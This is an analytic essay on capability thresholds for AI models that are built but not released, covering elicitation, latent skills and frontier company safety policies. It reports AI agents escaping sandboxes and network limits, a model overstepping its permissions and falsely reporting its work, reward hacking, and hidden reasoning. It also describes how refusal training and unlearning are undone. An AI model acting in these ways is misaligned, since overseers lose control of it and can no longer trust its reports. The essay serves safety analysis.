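# Capability thresholds for undeployed AI systems: proving what a model could do

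## Models that are built but not released, and why they need thresholds

An undeployed model is a fully or partly trained AI model that the public cannot use. Some are a few weeks from launch, while others will never leave the company that built them, though its staff may use them every day. Such models drew wide attention in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI systems, each disclosed models that they had decided not to release or had no plans to release.

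Developers try to manage the dangers of advanced AI with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards, reporting or a halt. OpenAI's safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has one for hacking. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a model reaches the "critical" level if it can potentially discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in a range of well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. Thousands of outsiders can try a model once it is on sale and argue about whether it fits that description, but they can't try an undeployed model, which may be no less able to do damage.

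### Weights, training and testing

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers measure a model's size by counting them. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

Training adjusts those numbers, usually in two stages. During pretraining, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. OpenAI said it trained its 2019 model GPT-2 "to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers make it practical to use by showing it good answers,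 training it to refuse certain requests, and using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, throughout training, so someone could run even a half-trained model.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In one such test, Anthropic measured how often its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and the later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* on the technology site The Decoder. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its users and developer intend, and a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

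### The kinds of undeployed model

A withheld model is one whose developer has decided against general release. The developer may still let selected outsiders use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A withheld model is shelved if the developer had planned a launch and dropped it because of test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Other models are undeployed because training has stopped partway. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) got past network restrictions during a training run that should have been offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and the company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful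 models. By 17 November, OpenAI had only recently resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Companies also keep some models for internal deployment, which means using them for real tasks such as writing code or running experiments. Anthropic described one such model, "Model 2", in an August 2026 risk report. It appeared to be stronger than the company's best public models, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

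These conditions overlap and change. A paused model may resume training and go on sale, and almost every released model was first used internally. OpenAI employees used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

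### Three decisions against release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version and published a much smaller one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including convincing fake news. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan for the full model. It released the full model, including the weights, in November 2019 and presented the process as a test case for developers of more powerful systems.

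MIT Technology Review reported at the time that researchers disagreed about whether this was a sensible precaution or a publicity stunt. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release had achieved little because other people could easily reproduce the work, though she said the precedent might be useful. The feared harms never appeared, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was wrong to wait, because people who wanted such a model could already get one elsewhere by the time of the full release, according to The Decoder.

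Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. It gave the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason in the system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes about a new model. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, for defensive security work only. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they fit with what some outsiders had noticed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports,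 which had been mostly rubbish, had suddenly improved.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios observed in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough.

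OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The company had planned an October launch but announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not go ahead. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said it also showed more deception than its predecessor, at times giving a false account of what it had and hadn't done. Jain said OpenAI wants a model that doesn't give up when a task gets difficult, but such a model is harder to keep within its limits.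 Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company continued to refine the underlying model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions, and the company's stated reasons did not include a capability threshold. OpenAI had judged the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, to have reached the "critical" level for hacking. It slowed that model's release to add safety tests, then began rolling it out on 3 September, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers. Whether a model has been released is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it has dangerous capabilities.

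### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills (2026) made a much broader claim about undeployed models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026. Mills wrote that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The Axios article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They described arguments over whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. They disagreed about whether researchers would eventually solve the problem of control.

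Part of the worry concerns reinforcement learning, where a more capable model finds more ways to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, including by bypassing safety restrictions. The sources were also losing confidence in the common practice of supervising a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

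An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson addressed how powerful the unreleased models are.

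It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because employees see things that nobody else can but may also want to win an internal argument. Mills does point to some public evidence of the models' strength. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. This makes it quite believable that the internal models are ahead of the public ones. But skill in number theory is indirect evidence of skill in hacking or weapons design, which the most worrying thresholds concern.

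### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Theft is the simplest way an unreleased model could lead to harm. A thief who copies the weights can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything. OpenAI listed stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the precautions it took while developing GPT-6 Astra. A partly trained model needs this protection too, because a capable thief could finish training it.

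Employees and contractors already have access, so they don't need to steal anything. In their guide for companies that write risk reports on internal use, Maheshwari and colleagues include insiders among the threats to report on, and suggest giving regulators the details in confidence. OpenAI appears to take this threat seriously. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes that model's system card, in which the company claims to have strengthened its internal security against malicious people and unauthorised actions by the models themselves.

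A model's unauthorised actions can do harm even if every employee is honest. An agent under test has tools, a goal and often some connection to other computers, and it may pursue the goal in ways its developer never approved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and posted details of the escape on public websites.

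The last route, which is slower, is that a developer can use an undeployed model to build a stronger one. According to the August risk report, Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, all of which are also part of AI research. If the model speeds up that research, the company may reach the next dangerous capability before it has safeguards ready, and a fault in the model's work could carry over into its successor. OpenAI has a threshold for this kind of ability, which it calls AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it deployed externally that met the "High" level, but an internal model may have met it earlier.

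Withholding a model still removes a great deal of risk. The public is by far the largest group of potential misusers, and it includes people no AI company would hire. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attack a hospital. A product with 100 million users would then have about 100 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would most likely have none. Limited access also gives defenders a head start. The programmer Willison, who was not among the trusted partners for Mythos Preview, thought the security risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. Jain defended a similar distinction in a statement to CNBC, reported in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well but sets "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to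 users.

This is a good argument about misuse by customers, but not about much else. A thief has already shown both motive and skill, so the one-in-a-million estimate gives no reassurance about theft. An agent can also escape from a test, or a research team can use one model to train another, without any customers being involved.

### Rules made for the day of release

After GPT-2, the industry settled on a routine that The Decoder describes as securing a model first and then releasing it. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards and publishes a system card before launch. A company may never complete these steps for a model it doesn't release, and it may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that frameworks written for external deployment may fail to address the risks of internal use, although newer rules in California, New York and the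 European Union impose some duties related to internal use.

Outsiders also have very little to judge by. After a launch, customers and independent researchers produce many outputs that anyone can examine, and a company that understates its model's abilities will probably be found out. For Model 2, the public has only a few remarks from Anthropic, which reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic itself was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A threshold for such a model has to work without a launch or a public record, and the company that would have to act on it holds nearly all the evidence.

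## What it means for a model to have a capability it has not shown

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and people use "can" in several senses. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether one of its undeployed models can write working attacks on a web browser. The company's logs show that the model has already written one, for an engineer who was testing a repair. Testers then ask for an attack 100 times in the ordinary way, and the model refuses 97 times, fails twice and succeeds once. When they reword the request so that the model stops refusing, it succeeds 30 times in 100. After an engineer trains it further on a few hundred worked examples, it succeeds 70 times in 100.

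The log records what the model did. The 1% is its default success rate, the 30% is roughly what its rate would be if it were trying, and the 70% is the rate it could reach after modification. All four answers are correct, but if the company's threshold is a 50% success rate, the model has crossed it only in the last sense.

A log that shows no attacks offers little reassurance, because perhaps nobody asked the model for one. The rate at which a model does something by default depends on both its skill and its willingness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of how models tend to behave, which often confuse a tendency with an ability or a refusal. The remaining ways to define capability are by what the model would do if it were trying and by what it could do after modification. Researchers call a capability latent when a model could do something under some feasible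 method of use or modification but nobody has yet seen it do so.

### What trying means for a model

Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something in terms of whether she would do it if she tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to language models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. These conditions include the prompt, the software around the model and how that software picks each word.

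The reliability requirement is needed because a program that prints random words will eventually print a working browser attack, and nobody would conclude that it can hack. The requirement about what explains the output excludes coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

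"Trying" here doesn't require the model to want anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change when a tester alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when she alters it in a way that doesn't. If she replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is following the instruction to output 57 will not. She discards every output that fails the test and measures success on the rest.

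This works well for sums but is harder to apply to hacking, where a model may write a different program each time it gets the same request, so the tester has to compare what the programs do rather than their text. A worse problem is that a model could deliberately put a small, fatal bug into every attack it writes. Its attacks would still change with the browser version and stay much the same when the tester rephrased the request, so she would count them as attempts and record a model that tries and fails. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is best, and that testers may need to examine a model's internal computation. They explain what it means for a model to succeed if it tries, but they don't give a dependable way of knowing that it tried.

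### Models that always refuse

The conditional analysis works well for models with ordinary refusal training. A refusal is much the same whichever browser the user names, so it isn't sensitive to the details of the task and the tester discards it. If the model refuses 97 requests in 100, the tester judges its skill on the other three. Harding and Sharadin warn that a verdict based on so few attempts is weak. Still, they think refusal training usually leaves the underlying capability intact, since it changes the weights only slightly, a little further training undoes it, and people get around it with clever prompts.

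Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt. The tester would have nothing to measure. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They compare the model to a person who would dance if she tried but can't bring herself to try, a well-known type of counterexample to the conditional analysis of human ability. One repair is to count only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of producing, so a model that always refuses would lack the capability.

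Treating a model as lacking a capability it has not shown seems wrong for a danger threshold, because the weights may hold nearly everything an attacker needs. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples) on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back. Harding and Sharadin can reply that fine-tuning creates a new model, so the old one lacked the ability and the new one has it. That is consistent, but it does not help a company whose old model is one cheap training run away from the new one. More usefully, they suggest in passing that the computing power needed to fine-tune a model until it succeeds could measure how hard the capability is to bring out.

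### Capability at a given budget

That suggestion leads to a definition that doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do. Elicitation is the name for the methods that bring out the best performance a model can give, and an elicitation budget is the money, time, skill, data and computing power that someone may spend on them. The capability of a model *M* on a task *T* at a budget *b* is then the highest expected score that any method costing at most *b* obtains:

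*C*(*M*, *T*, *b*) = the maximum, over all methods *e* with cost(*e*) ≤ *b*, of the expected score of *M* on *T* using *e*

If $200 of fine-tuning removes a model's refusal training, the model has the capability at a budget of $200, even if it refuses every request at a budget of zero. The capability can never fall as the budget rises, because an attacker with more money can still use the cheaper method. Any test that stays within the budget gives a lower bound on the capability, allowing for chance. If testers get 30%, the capability is at least 30%, and the difference between that score and the true maximum is the elicitation gap.

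The choice of budget can greatly change the answer. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compared pretrained models with fully fine-tuned versions. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. This shows how little of a model may need to change, though the number of parameters doesn't measure the cost in dollars, since someone still has to supply the training examples.

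A claim of latent capability is therefore incomplete until it specifies the task, the success rate and the budget. "This model can hack hospitals" is too vague to test, but it could be restated as "This model can break into at least 30% of fully updated hospital servers of a given type, after two skilled engineers have spent a month and $50,000 on it." People can then argue about whether engineers with that skill, time and money are likely to try.

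Evaluators should choose the required success rate as carefully as the budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two cut-offs for the probability that a model solves a problem within a computing budget. Success is practically impossible below the first, which is close to zero, and the model is reliable above the second. Many dangerous skills may lie between them. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts is useless to a surgeon, but an attacker who can try 100 times and check each result has an 87% chance of at least one success. Harding and Sharadin also say that the required reliability should depend on the capability, and that a single success may be cause for concern for some harmful capabilities.

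The effort a method requires should include the effort of finding it. A specialist may need three months to discover a sentence that stops a model from refusing, but once she publishes it, anyone can use it with almost no effort. An estimate of capability therefore needs a date. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities in numerous models, sometimes long after release.

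The definition is uninformative if the budget is unlimited. Anyone with a few billion dollars could ignore the model and train a better one from scratch, so even a very weak model would count as capable of almost anything. A high score is evidence about the model only if the model contributed much of it.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The main objection to using fine-tuning as evidence is that the training itself may have taught the model the capability. Six years of medical school would turn many people into competent surgeons, but that doesn't mean they could operate beforehand. Similarly, if an engineer trains a model on several hundred browser attacks and it then writes browser attacks, she may have shown only that her examples were good.

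Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent skill and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb during training. The model's loss on an example measures, in bits, how badly it predicted the right answer. If it gave the right answer a probability of one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. Their measure, the excess description length, is the sum of the losses on all *n* training examples, each measured before the model trains on that example, minus *n* times the finished model's average loss on fresh examples.

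Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per example and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 after the first ten and stays there, so its total excess over 0.5 is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. The other improves steadily, so its excess averages 0.75 bits and totals 750. Their scores before and after training are identical, but it looks as if the first model mostly needed to be shown which of its existing skills to use, while the second had to learn something.

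Experiments support the idea. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example was often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the answers, the measure fell to nearly zero, as it should if it tracks learning rather than effort. However, the measure depends on the training method, the theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, and the largest models tested had 14 billion parameters.

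There is probably no sharp line between fine-tuning that reveals a capability and fine-tuning that creates one. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found that fine-tuning mostly reweighted internal channels that the pretrained model already had, which suggests that it revealed existing abilities. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning could make models that link images with words more semantically skilled than they were after pretraining, though in some runs the gain was temporary. A developer that tests only the final version of a model could therefore miss a skill that survives in an earlier checkpoint. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), fine-tuning led a model to correctly answer 22 of 379 terms that were not in its training examples,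 most of which it already half knew. It seems wrong to say either that training simply taught the model those terms or that the model knew them all along.

### Running the same training on a weaker model

When facts are isolated, a tester can largely avoid teaching a model the answers by training it on some facts and testing it on others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used this method on models that had undergone "unlearning", a type of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They retrained a model on 628 of the supposedly deleted facts and tested it on 157 others that nobody could work out from the first group. This recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model would otherwise have had, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The method needs a control to show that the same training does not improve the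 test score of a model that never learned either group of facts. Deeb and Roger also explain that measuring how quickly a model relearns something isn't enough, because without a baseline nobody can say whether 100 training steps is fast or slow.

It is harder to tell whether training revealed or taught a skill than a fact, because practice on one browser flaw helps with the next. As a control, a tester can run the same procedure on a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the skill. Both models should get the same examples, the same amount of training and the same search for good settings, and the test problems should not appear in the examples. Suppose the suspect model's score rises from 10% to 60% and the control's rises from 8% to 14%. The suspect gained 50 points and the control gained 6, so what the control learned doesn't explain the other 44 points.

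This is good evidence that the suspect model's score didn't come from the training alone, but it doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. A stronger model may learn faster. An experienced programmer who had never studied security would get far more out of a week's course on hacking than a beginner would, but that wouldn't show she could hack before the course. The 44 points could also be too low, because some of the control's 6 points may come from a weak latent skill of its own.

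One way to narrow this down is to teach both models something neither could already know, such as how to find flaws in programs written in an invented language. If the suspect gains 12 points more than the control, faster learning might account for about 12 of the 44 points, leaving 32 to explain. It would also help to use a control closer to the suspect in general ability, such as a model of the same size whose developer had removed all material on hacking from its training data. Outsiders would rarely have such a model, and even the developer might have to pay for another large training run to get one.

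### Whether the difference matters to a threshold

Suppose a thief copies the suspect model's weights, collects the same few hundred examples and runs the same training. He gets a 60% success rate and can do the same harm whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. An insider is in an even stronger position because he may already have the company's examples and computers. For these two dangers, a threshold should cover every capability that the likely attacker has the resources to draw out of the model or train into it. American gun law uses a similar test of whether an object can be readily converted into a working firearm.

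A thief could have started with a public model instead, so the best control for measuring what he gains from theft is the strongest model he could already get. If that model reaches 14% after the same training and the undeployed model reaches 60%, stealing the undeployed model gains him 46 points. If the public model reaches 58%, he gains almost nothing, regardless of how the undeployed model acquired its skill.

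Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, describes in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* how a team of testers can stand in for human attackers. The test gives a fair upper limit on what attackers could get the model to do, as long as the team has at least as much skill and labour as the attackers. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might use a model. But methods improve, and no team can represent the whole research community, so Redwood suggests repeating the tests from time to time. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can react to a bad result. A thief can keep the weights for years and wait for better methods, so a testing budget based on this year's methods is too small to cover what he could do.

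Whether a skill was revealed or taught still affects how far to trust the company's estimate of an attacker's costs. Donoway and colleagues argue that someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, while a skill that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. If 500 examples revealed the skill, five might have been enough, and the company's estimate could be far too high.

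Whether a skill was already in the weights or was taught during testing also matters when the danger comes from the model's own actions. Redwood treats this danger separately from human misuse, because an unusual input during real work might draw out behaviour that no test produced. That can happen with a skill the weights already hold. But an agent that escapes its test environment will not usually have several hundred worked examples and the means to retrain itself. A 60% score that came mainly from teaching is therefore much weaker evidence of what the agent might do that day than of what a thief could do with the model later.

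## Setting a threshold that applies before release

To set a capability threshold, a developer has to choose what to measure, what result is too high, and what to do when a model reaches it. For an undeployed model, the developer must also decide how early the threshold starts to apply, since there may never be a launch to trigger it.

### Four things to measure

A developer can state a danger threshold in terms of training compute, prediction error, capability or expected harm.

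A developer can estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, before training begins and without running the model or getting past its refusals. That is useful when outsiders can't test the model, and some AI laws define which models they cover by training compute. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because a new training method that needs a quarter of the compute can produce an equally dangerous model well below the old limit. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 and found them divided on compute thresholds. Some liked having a simple measure that outsiders can verify, while others thought developers could game it and that it would soon be out of date. They widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

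Developers usually measure prediction error as log-perplexity, a model's average error per token (a word or part of a word) on text it has not seen. A lower value means better prediction, so a rule could require a developer to stop training when log-perplexity falls to a certain value. Engineers already track log-perplexity throughout pretraining, so the rule could apply to a model that is only half trained. But log-perplexity doesn't show which skills the model has learned, and later reinforcement learning could make the model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

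A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability, such as being able to break into hospital servers. This suits undeployed models, because a model with that ability has it whether or not it has been released. The drawback is that someone has to measure the ability, and a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over a period such as a year. It is the closest of the four to what people care about, and it puts the harms from hacking and biological weapons on a common scale. It is also the hardest to estimate, and it depends on who can use the model.

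### From capability to expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability-based thresholds from outcome-based ones. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking are capability-based, since they describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold is outcome-based, since a model reaches it by giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

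To compare the two, Anterola and colleagues convert capabilities into expected annual harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected annual harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor to adjust for access. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and less than 1 if access is restricted. It can be more than 1 if the weights are public, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

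Suppose that without AI there are 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The annual harm is $100 million. If a publicly available model would double the attempts and raise the success rate to 5%, the annual harm would be $500 million, an increase of $400 million. If the developer instead keeps the model internal, with an exposure factor of 0.01, the increase is only $4 million, which seems to suggest that undeployed models are little cause for concern.

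But a thief could make restricted weights public. If the exposure factor for public weights is 3, theft would bring the additional harm to $1.2 billion. With a 10% chance of theft in a given year, the expected additional harm is 0.9 × $4 million + 0.1 × $1.2 billion, or about $124 million, and nearly all of it comes from theft. If the company puts the chance of theft at 1% instead, the expected additional harm drops to about $16 million. A company could thus get an undeployed model under an outcome-based threshold, but not a capability-based one, by being optimistic about its own security, without learning anything new about the model.

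Test results enter the calculation mainly through *P*. Many attacks succeed only if every step does, so Anterola and colleagues multiply together the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones worked. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. A moderate improvement on tests of single steps can therefore mean a very large increase in harm. Their main evidence about capability comes from a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. They consider it the best public proxy for this skill, though not a direct estimate of success against real companies.

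The other inputs are much less certain. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported figure as a lower bound and describe their own attack volumes, success probabilities and exposure factors as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. A figure this uncertain is a poor reason to dismiss a direct finding that a model can do something dangerous. The calculation is more useful for working out how capable a model has to be before anyone should worry.

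### What three companies require

Company policies differ on whether a threshold can stop work on a model or only its release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions under which the company would halt development.

The table compares the main levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. CB-1 and CB-2 stand for Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

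| Level and date of text | What the model can do | Before release | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, or automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; for hacking, also safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, or exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then those safeguards throughout | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
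| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons with catastrophic potential | Security controls against theft of the weights | Filters on conversations, access controls and continued testing of both |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | Stand in for the few specialists who could develop a new weapon of that kind | Security at least as strong as for CB-1 | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1, covering more uses |
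| Anthropic, automated research (July 2026) | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Records of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour and a risk report with outside review | In-house testers who find more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level (April 2026) | Give enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Security controls; at advanced AI research levels, coverage of large-scale internal use | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

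OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest example of a threshold that doesn't depend on release. The company must protect a model at this level during development "irrespective of deployment plans". Its High level mostly concerns release. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The only specific safeguard listed for that level is security, so OpenAI's staff could still use the model for research as much as they liked.

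Anthropic's levels bind the company less, although they look similar in a table. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter industry recommendations on its own. Its earlier commitments were stronger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restricted possession as well as release, allowing the company to "deploy or store a model" only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

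Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument about competitors supports continued training, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous model poorly protected.

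The policy also has a gap for undeployed models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models did, either from automated research or from the model's own sabotage. A model that is much better at designing biological weapons doesn't trigger this duty while it is used only internally, but would if it were released publicly. The policy has no hacking threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic had put off defining one and then dropped the category in February 2026, so the company was not following a hacking threshold in its own policy when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners two months later.

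Google has moved towards acting earlier. In a 2025 announcement, since updated, it wrote that it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and protection in proportion to the risk once it becomes significant. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups, both of which matter for a model that never leaves the company.

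Thresholds for automated research are particularly hard to apply before release because they can depend on a speed-up that has already happened. One of Anthropic's tests requires the pace of AI progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause. If progress would normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81, which is two years' progress in one. OpenAI's Critical level has a similar test, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and the speed-up lasts for several months. OpenAI rightly calls this a "lagging indicator", because by the time anyone can measure a sustained acceleration, an undeployed model may have been causing it for months. Both companies therefore have an alternative test based on what the model can do, which could give an earlier warning.

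The experts in Schuett and colleagues' 2024 survey disagreed about many of the same choices, with no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold or how many tiers there should be. Most thought a company should disclose that a model had crossed a threshold, but they didn't agree on what else it should do. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool, because what they refer to is hard to measure. There was more agreement that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below them. The survey may have encouraged support for thresholds, since it had no direct question about whether they were appropriate.

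### How early to act

A developer that waits for a test to show a dangerous level of capability will probably act too late, because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability and the model may improve before the next test. The safety buffer is the gap between that level and the test result that triggers action.

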